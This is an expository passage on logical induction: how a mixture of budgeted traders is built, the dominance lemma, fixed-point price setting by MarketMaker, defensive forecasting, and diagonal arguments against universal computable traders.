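As written, each day's order is a sum over infinitely many copies, which no program could add up one by one. Because of the late starts, only traders 1 to n are active on day n, so copies of later traders contribute nothing. Each active trader still has a copy for every budget, but the copies with very large budgets are all the same.

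To see why, suppose the firm can calculate a number C that exceeds the total size of each active trader's orders so far. No active trader can be down by as much as C, so every copy with a budget above C places the same order as the original. These copies have a combined weight of 2<sup>−k</sup> × (2<sup>−C−1</sup> + 2<sup>−C−2</sup> + …) = 2<sup>−k−C</sup>, and the firm can replace them with a single copy of the original at that weight.

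On day 3, for example, the firm runs three traders. If C is 10, it needs ten budgeted copies and one unbudgeted copy of each trader, or 33 orders in all. The sum of these orders exactly equals the infinite sum.

The firm has to calculate C before it knows the day's prices. It can do this because each quantity in an order is a formula built from prices by a few simple operations, and every price lies between 0 and 1. For example, the difference between two prices is at most 1 in size, so five times that difference is at most 5. The firm works out a limit for each formula that holds at any prices, then adds up the limits.

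The result is a single finite order that a program can compute each day from the earlier prices and the deductive process's list. The program needs the list because each copy's budget depends on which worlds are plausible. Like any other trader's order, the firm's is a formula in the day's prices, and the market maker will need that formula to set those prices. The firm is computable but not necessarily efficiently computable, so it may not belong to the class it represents.

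### The firm's profit from one member

The result that makes the firm useful is what Garrabrant and colleagues call the dominance lemma. Let B<sub>n</sub> be the order for day n of trader k's copy with budget b, including the late start, and let F<sub>n</sub> be the firm's order. Then on every day n, in every world W plausible on that day,

W(F<sub>1</sub> + … + F<sub>n</sub>) ≥ 2<sup>−k−b</sup> × W(B<sub>1</sub> + … + B<sub>n</sub>) − 2.

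The firm's net worth is the weighted sum of all the copies' net worths. One term in that sum is the chosen copy's net worth times its weight, and the −2 allows for the worst that all the other copies can do. A copy with budget b′ never loses more than b′, and its weight is 2<sup>−k′−b′</sup>, so it can cost the firm at most b′ × 2<sup>−k′−b′</sup>. For trader k′, the costs over all budgets add up to at most

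2<sup>−k′</sup> × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

The sum in brackets is 2, because it splits into (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1, (1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/2, (1/8 + 1/16 + …) = 1/4, and so on, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Trader k′ can therefore cost the firm at most 2 × 2<sup>−k′</sup> dollars, and all the traders together can cost it at most 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2 dollars. So the firm can never be down by more than $2 in any plausible world, whatever the market and however badly the traders on its list do.

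Suppose that some trader on the list exploits the market. It still exploits the market after its late start, and so does its copy with a large enough budget. For any target, that copy's net worth exceeds the target on some day in some plausible world. On that day in that world, the firm's net worth is at least a fixed fraction of the copy's, minus $2. So the firm's net worth has no upper bound either, and since it can't fall below −$2, the firm exploits the market.

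The fraction can be very small. If the member is third on the list and needs a budget of $2, its copy has a weight of 1/32, and the lemma guarantees that the firm is ahead only once the copy has earned more than $64. If the member is twentieth and needs a budget of $10, the copy has to earn more than 2<sup>31</sup> dollars, about $2.1 billion.

These figures overstate the delay. If a budget of $2 is enough for the member, its copies with budgets of $3, $4 and so on place the same orders and make the same profit. Together with the $2 copy, they have a weight of 1/16. Since these copies are making money, the most the rest can lose falls from $2 to about $1.81, and the firm is sure to be ahead once the member has earned more than $29. For the trader with k = 20 and b = 10, the figure falls by roughly half, to about $1.1 billion.

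Changing the weights would matter more. The argument works with any positive weights that keep the total possible loss finite. If we replace 2<sup>−k</sup> with 1/(k(k+1)), which also sums to 1 across all k, the most the firm can lose is still $2. By the lemma's simple calculation, the trader with k = 20 and b = 10 then has to earn $860,160 instead of $2.1 billion, while the trader with k = 3 and b = 2 has to earn $96 instead of $64.

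Still, infinitely many traders can't all have equal weights, so some must have tiny ones. With the original weights, the trader that needs a budget of $4,999,999 to wait for "1+1=2" would have to earn a sum with about 1.5 million digits before the lemma guaranteed the firm a profit. The definition of exploitation allows this because it sets no deadline.

### When the firm succeeds and no member does

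If any member exploits the market, the firm does too. So to build a market that no member exploits, it is enough to find prices that the firm does not exploit. The converse does not follow, since the firm might exploit a market that no member exploits.

For a finite mixture of budgeted traders, the converse does hold. If each of ten budgeted traders had an upper limit on its gains, the weighted sum of those limits would be an upper limit for the mixture. So if the mixture's gains are unlimited, at least one of the ten has unlimited gains, and because its budget limits its losses, it exploits the market. This trader has never stopped trading, because stopping would have fixed its holdings and limited its gains. It has therefore always matched the trader it copies, so that trader exploits the market too.

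With infinitely many traders this reasoning fails, because infinitely many finite limits can add up to infinity. An invented example, which does not come from Garrabrant and colleagues, illustrates this. Every day k the market underprices one new true sentence, at 4<sup>−k</sup> dollars, and the deductive process lists that sentence the next day. The class consists of infinitely many traders, each of which trades only once. Trader k waits until day k and spends $1 on 4<sup>k</sup> shares of that day's sentence:

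| Trader | Price | Shares bought | Trader's gain | Weight in the firm | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cents | 4 | $3 | 1/2 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 6.25 cents | 16 | $15 | 1/4 | $3.75 |
| 3 | about 1.6 cents | 64 | $63 | 1/8 | about $7.88 |
| 10 | about 0.0001 cents | 1,048,576 | $1,048,575 | 1/1,024 | about $1,024 |

(Even a budget of $1 covers the trade, so all of trader k's copies make it in full, and their combined weight is 2<sup>−k</sup>.)

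No trader in this class exploits the market, since trader k gains 4<sup>k</sup> − 1 dollars and then stops trading. The firm gains about 2<sup>k</sup> dollars from trader k, so its total gain has no upper bound. It spends 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total, so the firm exploits the market.

The class in this example is artificially narrow. On each day k, a single trader could spend 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars on that day's sentence and buy 2<sup>k</sup> shares. It would gain about 2<sup>k</sup> dollars that day and never risk more than $1 in total, so it would exploit the market by itself. If a program can write down each day's sentence quickly, this trader is efficiently computable, because 2<sup>k</sup> has only about k binary digits. The example therefore doesn't apply to a class that contains this trader.

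The result also depends on the weights. With weights of 8<sup>−k</sup>, the firm would gain less than 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars from trader k, so its total gain would stay below $1. Two firms built from the same class must both exploit any market that some member exploits. If no member exploits a market, one firm can still exploit it while the other does not.

Infinitely many budgets can have the same effect as infinitely many traders. In another invented example, the class contains one trader. Like the earlier trader whose stakes kept growing, it buys batches of theorems at half price. For batch j it stakes all its winnings so far plus j dollars. Its net worth falls to −$1, rises to $1, falls to −$2, rises to $4, falls to −$3, rises to $11, falls to −$4, rises to $26, and so on. Its losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

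The copy with budget b stops after batch b and keeps its winnings, which are $1, $4, $11 and $26 for the first four budgets. Multiplying these by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 gives $0.50, $1, about $1.38 and about $1.63. The products keep rising towards $2, so their sum has no upper bound, and the firm exploits the market even though its only member does not. Here too, a slightly larger class would contain a trader that succeeds by itself, such as the earlier one that spends $1 on each batch.

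A market is therefore inexploitable relative to the class if the firm can't exploit it, but it can also be inexploitable relative to the class when the firm can. A forecaster that sets its prices against the firm may thus have to meet a stricter standard than the class requires. A proof that inexploitable markets exist is still valid under this stricter standard, but a firm's unlimited profit doesn't show that any one of its members also made unlimited profit.

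### Drawing a program at random

Another way to combine the traders is to choose one at random. The forum post *bounded oracle induction* describes a supertrader that draws a string of random bits each day and runs it as a program. It sets the budget by tossing a coin until the first tail, starting at $1 and adding $1 for each head, so a budget of b has probability 2<sup>−b</sup>, as in TradingFirm. All programs have the same time limit, instead of each being paired with a polynomial.

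The supertrader's trade is the average over everything it might draw, so probabilities take the place of weights. This favours short programs much more sensibly than weighting them by their position in a list. A random string begins with a given 20-bit program about once in a million draws. In a list ordered by length, the same program comes after about a million shorter strings, so if the kth entry had weight 2<sup>−k</sup>, the program would receive less than about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>.

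The traders also work differently. Each day, a program outputs a condition that the true world might meet, and this counts as spending $1 on shares of that condition at the market's price. If the market gives the condition a probability of 25%, the trader gets four shares, gains $3 if the condition is true and loses $1 if it is false. A program can spread its money over several conditions by choosing among them at random. If a program runs out of time, outputs an impossible condition or may be about to exceed its budget, the supertrader replaces its output with a condition that is always true. A share then costs $1 and pays $1, so the trade has no effect. Since a program can lose at most $1 a day, the supertrader can stop it just before it exceeds its budget, without scaling down its last order.

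The proof has the same structure as TradingFirm's. If a trader within the time limit exploits the market, so does a budgeted version of it, and if a budgeted trader exploits the market, so does the supertrader. The supertrader can't exploit the market because the market is almost the same mixture as the supertrader, with a small uniform component added.

A drawback of the construction is that it relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle itself. The $1 limit on each day's loss excludes some traders that Garrabrant and colleagues allow, while random choice permits some trades that are too long for their traders to write down. The post conjectures that neither kind of inexploitability implies the other, so the two supertraders probably represent different classes.

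## Setting prices that a given trader cannot beat

Garrabrant and colleagues use a procedure called MarketMaker to find prices that the firm cannot beat. The procedure works against any single trader. Each day, before setting prices, it receives the trader's order as a formula in those prices, so it can calculate what the trader would do at any prices.

### One sentence and one trader

Suppose a trader trades shares in only one sentence, φ, and orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares when the price is p dollars. At 50 cents it buys one share and gains 50 cents if φ is true. At 70 cents it sells one share and gains 70 cents if φ is false. The market maker therefore sets the price at 60 cents, where the trader orders nothing and gains nothing whether φ is true or false.

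If a trader buys at every price, the market maker sets the price at $1. For example, a trader that orders 2 − p shares at price p then buys one share for $1, so it breaks even if φ is true and loses $1 if φ is false. If a trader sells at every price, the market maker sets the price at zero. The trader then receives nothing for its shares and owes $1 on each if φ is true.

If the order varies continuously with the price, it must be positive at all prices, negative at all prices, or zero at some price, because an order that is positive at one price and negative at another must pass through zero somewhere in between. In each case, the market maker can set a price that the trader cannot beat.

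The market maker can set the price using only the trader's formula, without knowing whether φ is true. That formula may combine the orders of several traders. For example, 10 × (0.6 − p) is the sum of one trader's 5 × (0.9 − p) and another's 5 × (0.3 − p). At 60 cents, the first trader buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so their combined order is zero.

Now suppose that φ is a theorem already on the deductive process's list, and that each of these two traders has a budget of $3. The seller loses 40 cents on each share, or 60 cents a day, so its budget is gone after five days. On day 6 only the buyer's order is left, and the market maker raises the price to 90 cents. In the full algorithm, too, the market maker never consults the list of theorems, which affects prices only through the traders' budgets.

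### Many sentences at once

An order usually covers many sentences, and the quantity of each can depend on all the prices. For example, if sentences A and B have prices a and b, a trader might order b − a shares of A and 1 − a − b shares of B.

If both prices start at 30 cents, the trader buys no A but buys 0.4 of a share of B. Raising B to 70 cents stops it from buying B, but it now buys 0.4 of a share of A. Raising A to 70 cents makes it sell B, lowering B to 30 cents then makes it sell A, and lowering A to 30 cents returns both prices to where they started. Correcting one price at a time therefore repeats the same four changes forever, even though the trader would order nothing if both prices were 50 cents.

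Garrabrant and colleagues' fixed point lemma shows that suitable prices exist for every continuous order. It relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube into itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, because each price lies between 0 and 1. Let V be such a list, and let x<sub>φ</sub>(V) be the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at those prices, with sales counted as negative. The map adjusts each price as follows:

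fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + x<sub>φ</sub>(V))).

The map raises the price of φ by the number of shares the trader buys, or lowers it by the number the trader sells, but never above 1 or below 0. The proof uses only the direction of the change, so it doesn't matter that the map adds shares to dollars, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd. In the example, the map takes (a, b) to (b, 1 − a). This rotates the square of possible price pairs a quarter turn about its centre, so only the centre, where both prices are 50 cents, stays fixed.

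The map is continuous because the orders are, so Brouwer's theorem gives a list of prices V* that the map leaves unchanged. The map raises the price of any sentence the trader buys, unless that price is already $1, and lowers the price of any sentence the trader sells, unless it is already zero. Under V*, which the map does not change, the trader therefore buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, as in the case of a single sentence.

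The value of the whole order in a world W is the sum, over all the sentences in it, of

x<sub>φ</sub>(V*) × (W(φ) − V*(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. If the trader buys φ, the first factor is positive and the second is 0 or −1. If it sells φ, the first factor is negative and the second is 0 or 1. No term is ever positive, so the order makes no profit in any world. This includes worlds that the deductive process has ruled out, and even worlds where "A and B" is true but A is false.

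MarketMaker sets a price of zero for every sentence that the trader's order leaves out. The forecaster loses nothing by this, since the trader doesn't buy or sell those sentences that day.

### Prices that a program can find

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that V* exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. V* may also include irrational prices, although a market's prices must be rational. For example, a trader that orders ½ − p² shares abstains only when p is the irrational number 1/√2, or about 70.71 cents.

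MarketMaker therefore lets the trader make a profit of at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n in any world. At 70 cents, this trader buys 0.01 of a share and can gain at most 0.3 cents. The allowance on day 8 is about 0.39 cents, so a price of 70 cents is close enough through day 8. On day 9 the allowance falls to about 0.2 cents, and MarketMaker needs a better approximation, such as 70.7 cents, which keeps the possible gain below 0.005 cents.

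Some list of fractions always meets the condition. The trader's greatest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at V*, so it stays below 2<sup>−n</sup> for all prices close enough to V*, and some lists of fractions are that close. A program can therefore try the lists one by one and stop at the first that meets the condition. As with Budgeter, each test only requires checking a finite table.

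The allowances of $½, $¼, $⅛, and so on total less than $1 after any number of days. The trader's net worth therefore never reaches $1 in any world, so the trader does not exploit the market, however much it loses. A constant allowance, even a hundredth of a cent a day, would not guarantee this, because the trader's gains could then grow without limit.

### The complete algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues call the complete algorithm LIA, short for "logical induction algorithm". On day n, MarketMaker takes the firm's order and searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world. Those prices are the forecaster's probabilities for day n and become part of the price history that the firm uses on day n + 1.

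These results show that LIA is a logical inductor. Both procedures are computable, so the market is too. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited it. By the dominance lemma, the firm would also exploit it, so the firm's plausible net worth would have no upper bound. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's net worth below $1 in every world, so no such trader exists.

The same two results put a definite limit on each trader's profit. Since the firm's net worth stays below $1, the lemma implies that the net worth of trader k's copy with budget b stays below 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars, where the 3 is this $1 plus the $2 in the lemma. The third trader on the list can never make $96 on a budget of $2, and the twentieth can never make about $3.2 billion on a budget of $10. These limits hold from the first day, whereas the definition of exploitation only says that some limit exists. However,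 they are very high for traders far down the list.

### What the search costs

Finding a single price takes little computation. The market maker can try 50 cents, see whether the trader buys or sells there, discard half of the range accordingly, and repeat on the rest. Vovk and colleagues used ten such halvings in their experiments, enough to locate the price to within a tenth of a cent.

Halving doesn't work when there are many sentences to price at once, and the quarter-turn example shows that prices may never settle if they simply follow the trader's orders. So MarketMaker tries every possible list of prices. For 20 sentences priced in whole cents there are 101<sup>20</sup> lists, or about 10<sup>40</sup>, and some allowances need prices much finer than whole cents.

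Producing the firm's order is also slow. Position 46 in the list of traders described earlier pairs the first program with the time limit n<sup>10</sup> + 10. On day 46, the firm may have to run that program for about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps, which would take more than a year at a billion steps a second.

Even with a faster algorithm, we wouldn't know how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no program can calculate how many days it will take for a theorem's price to come within a given distance of $1 and stay there. If such a program existed, one could test whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which φ's price is further below $1 than the program's bound for theorems. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, then by non-dogmatism its price stays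 some fixed distance below $1 in the long run, so the second search succeeds. Since one search always finishes, this would be a general method for deciding whether a sentence is a theorem, and no such method exists.

For these reasons, Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggest that a version might predict well if it had a narrow subject, a limited set of very fast traders and a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, but they did not test one.

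### "My price today is below 50 cents"

This example shows why the construction needs continuous orders. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". (A standard technique due to Gödel lets us write such sentences in arithmetic.) Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise.

If the market maker sets the price at 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid 49 cents for a share worth $1. If it sets the price at 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader has received 50 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price.

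The same trader causes a milder problem with an ordinary sentence, such as one about a digit of π. It buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any higher one, so whatever the price, it gains in some world. MarketMaker's guarantee therefore fails. The trader is sure to be right about χ, but it might still lose on the π sentence because the digit doesn't depend on the price.

A continuous trader can't do this. Suppose it orders 100 × (0.5 − p) shares of χ, up to a maximum of one share either way. It buys a full share at 49 cents, sells a full share at 51 cents and does nothing at 50 cents, so the market maker sets the price there. χ is then false, and anyone who sold a share would make 50 cents, but this trader sells none. A trader with a steeper formula might buy a full share at 49.99 cents and sell one at 50. The market maker would then set the price at 49.995 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues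 interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices.

They also prove that a logical inductor learns to handle such sentences. Suppose that each day n has its own sentence, "my price on day n is below 80 cents". The price of each day's sentence on that day tends to 80 cents as n grows. If these prices kept falling clearly below 80 cents, the sentences would be true, and a trader could make more than 20 cents on each by buying. If they kept rising clearly above it, the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The prices end up so close to 80 cents that no efficiently computable trader can profit from guessing which side they will fall on. The share of these sentences that are true also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

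### Traders that switch abruptly

One objection is that real traders don't behave like this. An order to buy 100 shares if the price is 50 cents or less is ordinary, but it is not a continuous function of the price. Protecting a forecaster only against continuous traders might therefore seem to exclude the most natural critics.

One defence is that every computable trader is continuous anyway. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, notes that mathematicians often regard continuity as a necessary condition for computability. If a program reads a price digit by digit and gets 0.4999 followed by more nines, it can't determine that the price is below 0.5, however many digits it reads, because the nines may go on forever. This defence doesn't help logical induction much, because prices there are exact fractions, which a program can quickly compare with ½.

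Alternatively, as Garrabrant and colleagues mention, a trader could specify a range of acceptable orders at each price. It could then switch from buying to selling at 50 cents, provided that at exactly 50 cents it would accept any order in between, including none. This fits many real instructions reasonably well, because someone who sets a limit of 50 cents may not care much whether the order goes through at exactly that price.

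The most general reply lets the forecaster choose its price at random. Take the abrupt trader and an ordinary sentence, and let the forecaster toss a coin to decide between 49 and 51 cents. The trader buys at 49 and sells at 51:

| | Price is 49 cents | Price is 51 cents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence is true | +51 cents | −49 cents | +1 cent |
| Sentence is false | −49 cents | +51 cents | +1 cent |

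The trader expects to gain one cent. If the forecaster chooses between 49.9 and 50.1 cents instead, the expected gain falls to a tenth of a cent.

Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves that a forecaster who randomizes its prices can withstand any bettor, even one whose orders jump as the price changes. His method replaces the bettor's order at each price with a weighted average of its orders at nearby prices. This average changes continuously with the price, so there is a price at which the averaged order can gain at most a tiny amount. The forecaster then picks one of the prices near it at random, using the same weights. For a yes-or-no event, it never needs more than two prices, and they can be arbitrarily close together.

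In Vovk's version, the forecaster also bets against the random number generator. Vovk shows that the bettor's capital can exceed the forecaster's winnings from these side bets by only a small percentage. The bettor can therefore get rich only if the forecaster does too, which would be evidence that the random numbers were faulty.

But randomising works only if the event does not depend on which price the forecaster draws, and χ does depend on it. If the draw gives 49 cents, χ is true and the trader has bought it. If the draw gives 51 cents, χ is false and the trader has sold it. The trader makes 51 cents either way. Randomising resolves the objection for ordinary sentences, but a forecaster that prices statements about its own prices still needs some restriction on how sharply traders can react.

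Statisticians ran into the same problem. Vovk and colleagues discuss an example due to Dawid, in which an event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 50%. In this example, forecasts that beat a rich enough collection of continuous bettors tend to 50%, much like a logical inductor's price for χ. An observer who knows exactly which forecasts were below 50% can see that the forecaster was always wrong, but an observer who sees the forecasts only to finite precision cannot.

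### Defensive forecasting

The argument above for a single sentence is older than logical induction. Vovk and colleagues published it in 2005 as a result about a game between a forecaster and Skeptic. Skeptic starts each round by announcing how many shares it would buy at every possible price, as a continuous function of the price. The forecaster then sets the price, and everyone learns whether the event happened. Vovk and colleagues use the argument to prove that the forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing, even if an adversary chooses the events.

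This approach, called defensive forecasting, turns laws of probability into forecasting methods. It starts with a betting strategy that would make Skeptic rich if the forecasts broke a particular law. If the forecaster sets prices that this strategy cannot beat, the forecasts are sure to obey the law.

How good the forecasts are depends on the bettor. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in their survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give an example where the only requirement is that the average forecast match the average outcome. The forecaster can start with 0, then forecast 1 whenever the event has happened more often than its forecasts implied, and 0 otherwise. This amounts to repeating the previous day's outcome. After T days, the two averages differ by at most 1/T, which is almost the best possible, yet if wet and dry days alternate, the forecaster can be certain and wrong every day.

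Vovk and colleagues got more sensible forecasts from a bettor that checks whether events given a probability of about p happen about that often. They tried the resulting method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which roughly forecasts the proportion of ones so far. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, whereas Laplace's rule would still forecast about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. They rose again when the ones began, but paused around 50%.

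*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, contains the closest forerunner of MarketMaker. It extends the theorem to forecasts made up of many numbers, and its proof also uses a fixed point theorem. In the proof, either Skeptic's order is zero at some forecast, or it points outwards at some forecast on the boundary of the permitted range. In a cube of prices, pointing outwards means buying at $1 or selling at $0.

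Leonid Levin had proved a more general lemma in 1976, while studying what makes a sequence random. Suppose a forecast P gives a probability to every possible outcome ω. A test t(ω, P) can represent the final wealth of a bettor who starts with $1, when the forecast is P and the outcome is ω. For every P, the bettor's expected final wealth under P must be at most $1, so the bettor has no expected profit if the forecast probabilities are correct. The test must also satisfy a condition slightly weaker than continuity in P. Levin proved that, under these conditions, there is a forecast P for which t(ω, P) is at most 1 for every outcome ω.

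For a yes-or-no event, the proof is short. Let Y be the set of probabilities at which the bettor makes no profit if the event happens, and N the set at which it makes no profit if the event doesn't happen. Y contains 1, because at a probability of 1 the bettor's average wealth, which can't exceed $1, is its wealth if the event happens. Likewise, N contains 0. Every probability in between belongs to at least one of the sets, because a bettor that profited either way would have an average above $1. The continuity condition ensures that both sets include their endpoints, and two such sets can't cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping. At any probability in the overlap, the bettor makes no profit whether or not the event happens. With more outcomes, Levin's proof uses a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz to show that the corresponding sets all share a point.

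Levin could apply his lemma to a universal test, which rejects everything that any other test in its class rejects. The resulting forecast passes every test in the class, regardless of the outcome. But Péter Gács later showed that, for his version of the universal test, no program can compute such a forecast.

### What logical induction added

By 2016, researchers had firmly established that a forecaster can defeat any one continuous bettor, and fixed point theorems were a known way to prove it. Vovk had already used a shrinking allowance, proportional to 2<sup>−n</sup>, in 2007. Garrabrant and colleagues don't mention defensive forecasting in their survey of related work. They instead cite a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on prediction markets that learn.

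Garrabrant and colleagues added a universal opponent that a program can run. Vovk and colleagues had chosen a bettor for each purpose, and Levin's universal test had led to forecasts that no program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted only efficiently computable traders, so they could construct a single trader that represents the whole class, and a program can find prices that this trader cannot beat.

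They also handled bets that may never be settled, which do not arise in the games of Vovk and colleagues, by enforcing TradingFirm's budgets in every plausible world. This lets the method price all the sentences of a formal language at once, including sentences about the market itself.

Research on defensive forecasting has produced more practical methods. Those in Perdomo and Recht's survey keep a running total of past errors for each feature on a fixed list, such as whether the day is a Monday or follows rain. Each day, the forecaster chooses a price so that, whatever happens, the day's errors do not add to the overall pattern of past errors. If we treat the totals as coordinates of a point, each day's errors move the point at a right angle to its direction from the origin, or partly back toward it. If no move is longer than M, then by Pythagoras' theorem the point is at most M√T from the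 origin after T days, and the average error is at most M/√T. With M equal to 1, that bound is 1% after 10,000 days.

The forecaster finds each price by halving, as with a single sentence, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. So anyone who can list the relevant patterns in advance gets a fast method with a guarantee for every T. LIA works without such a list because it covers every pattern that an efficiently computable trader can exploit. However, it is far too slow to run, and nobody can calculate how long its prices will take to become accurate.

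## Whether a universal trader can belong to its own class

TradingFirm represents every efficiently computable trader, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that a program can compute its orders, not that one can do so in polynomial time. The obvious difficulty is that each trader on the firm's list has a polynomial time limit, but no single polynomial exceeds all of those limits. For example, a bound of n<sup>5</sup> steps on day n may be too low once the firm has to run a program whose limit is n<sup>6</sup> + 6.

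Budgets add to the firm's work. To find a trader's worst plausible loss, the firm checks a table that doubles in length with each extra sentence the trader trades, so 100 sentences need about 10<sup>30</sup> rows. The number of budgets can also be huge, because a trader needs only 51 digits to order 10<sup>50</sup> shares, and the firm may then have to consider a separate copy of the trader for every whole-dollar budget up to that size.

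A cleverer construction might avoid some of this, but no efficiently computable trader can replace the firm. Suppose that an efficiently computable trader U exploited every market that some efficiently computable trader exploits. Let MarketMaker set prices against U, so that U does not exploit the resulting market. MarketMaker gives a price of zero to every sentence that U's order leaves out. A rival can therefore run U's program each day, read the order, and buy one share of a sentence of the form "φ or not φ" that is missing from it. If the order names at most 10,000 sentences, at least one of the first 10,001 such tautologies must be missing. The rival pays nothing for a share that is worth $1 in every plausible world, so it gains $1 a day without risk. It is also efficiently computable, because it only adds a short search to U's computation. The rival therefore exploits a market that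 U does not, which contradicts the assumption about U.

The same rival exists for TradingFirm, but it has to run the firm, which makes it too slow to belong to the class. No efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices, but a trader with enough time to compute the firm's order would make $1 a day against them.

### A price path built against one trader

The rival's strategy depends on a diagonal argument, in which a program's own instructions are used to construct a case that defeats it. Svozil (2026), in *Against a Universal Trading Strategy*, gives a simpler version with a single asset. (This is the April version of the paper that became *Computable Countermarkets* in October.)

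Each day a trader looks at the prices so far and chooses a position. The position is positive if the trader holds shares and negative if it has sold shares it must buy back. The price then moves, and the trader gains the position times the change in price. Svozil considers total computable traders, whose programs finish on every possible price history, and requires their positions to be exact fractions.

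For any such trader, a second program can produce a price path on which every active position loses. It runs the trader's program and lowers the price by, say, 10% if the trader holds shares, or raises it by 10% if the trader has sold them. If the trader does nothing, the revised version moves the price anyway. In Svozil's example, the path is 100, 90, 99, 108.9:

| Price | Position | Next price | Gain |
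|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 share held | $90 | −$10 |
| $90 | 1 share sold | $99 | −$9 |
| $99 | none | $108.90 | $0 |

The trader loses $19. Its program determines the whole path, so someone could write down the prices in advance without watching it trade.

The argument needs exact positions because a program given only increasingly close approximations to a number may never determine whether the number is positive, negative or zero. Svozil proves that when a trader's positions are available only as approximations, some computable path still keeps the total gain at or below zero, although some active positions on that path might not lose.

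### A trader built against one price path

Svozil also proves a converse. If a program produces a price path that moves every day, some computable trader makes money on it every day. The trader runs the program to find tomorrow's price, then holds a share if the price will rise and sells one if it will fall. On the path above, the trader would gain $10, $9 and $9.90.

A bettor with limited capital can do much better. If it has $1 and the price is $100 with daily moves of 10%, it can sell a tenth of a share, gaining $1 if the price falls and losing $1 if it rises. It calculates each day's move in advance and stakes everything on it, so it doubles its money daily and has $1,024 after ten days. On any other path with 10% moves, it could go broke but never into debt.

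Together, these results show that no total computable trader is universal for the class of all total computable traders. Suppose some trader U were universal. U's total gain never rises above zero on the path built against it. But that path is computable and moves every day, so some other computable trader doubles its money daily on the same path. U therefore fails to exploit a path that a member of its class exploits. Giving U a small stake in the doubling trader doesn't help, because the combination is a new trader with a new path built against it.

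The proof also shows that the firm's construction fails for this class because no program can list all the total computable traders. If one could, we could budget the traders and mix them as TradingFirm does. The mixture would be a total computable trader that exploited whatever any member exploited, which we have just ruled out. A program can list the polynomial-time traders, but their mixture is not itself a polynomial-time trader.

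### Wealth that a program can only approach from below

Some classes do contain a universal member. The best-known example comes from the study of randomness, where bettors play against a sequence of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) traces this approach to Richard von Mises, who proposed in 1919 that a sequence is random if no rule for choosing which tosses to bet on changes the long-run frequency of 1s. Ville found a weakness in this definition by showing that, for any countable family of such rules, some sequence passes all their tests even though every initial stretch has at least as many 0s as 1s. A bettor with fixed starting capital can get rich on every such sequence.

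Ville therefore defined a sequence as random relative to a class of bettors if none of them gets rich on it. He could combine countably many bettors into one by taking a weighted sum. Bienvenu and Shen state that the sum wins if and only if some member wins, but in an infinite family the sum can win even when no member does, as happened with the firm.

Whether the sum belongs to the class depends on what programs have to be able to compute. Consider bettors whose wealth can only be approximated from below. For each string of results, a program prints rising lower bounds that approach the bettor's wealth but never reveal how close they are. Let these bettors also throw money away, so that the wealth d satisfies

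2d(x) ≥ d(x0) + d(x1),

where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by one more result. Such a d is called a supermartingale, and equality would make it a martingale.

We can list every member of this class without deciding which programs finish. We treat each program's output as a set of lower bounds, accepting a new bound only once it fits the inequality. A program that prints nonsense or runs forever then still yields a member of the class, though a poor bettor, possibly with no money. The weighted sum of all these bettors is also a member, because adding lower bounds on their wealth gives lower bounds on the sum.

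Levin proved the equivalent result for forecasts in 1970, and Claus-Peter Schnorr studied the betting version. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states it with an explicit constant. If ρ(x) is the probability that a forecaster in the class gives to the string x, the universal forecaster M satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2<sup>−K(ρ)</sup> ρ(x),

where K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ρ. A forecaster becomes a bettor by dividing its money between 0 and 1 in proportion to its probabilities. In these terms, the universal bettor always has at least about a millionth of the wealth of any member with a 20-bit program.

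M, the basis of Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, predicts computable sequences very well. A bound in Hutter's paper implies that if a 100-bit program generates the sequence, M gives the actual next digit a probability below one half at most 138 times, however long the sequence runs.

However, nobody can trade on M's behalf. To place a bet, a bettor must know how much more money it would have after a 1 than after a 0, and lower bounds on two amounts don't determine their difference. If the current bounds are $3 after a 0 and $5 after a 1, later ones might be $30 and $6. Svozil makes this point about turning such wealth into orders. The diagonal argument doesn't apply for the same reason, since no program can work out which result would lose the bettor money.

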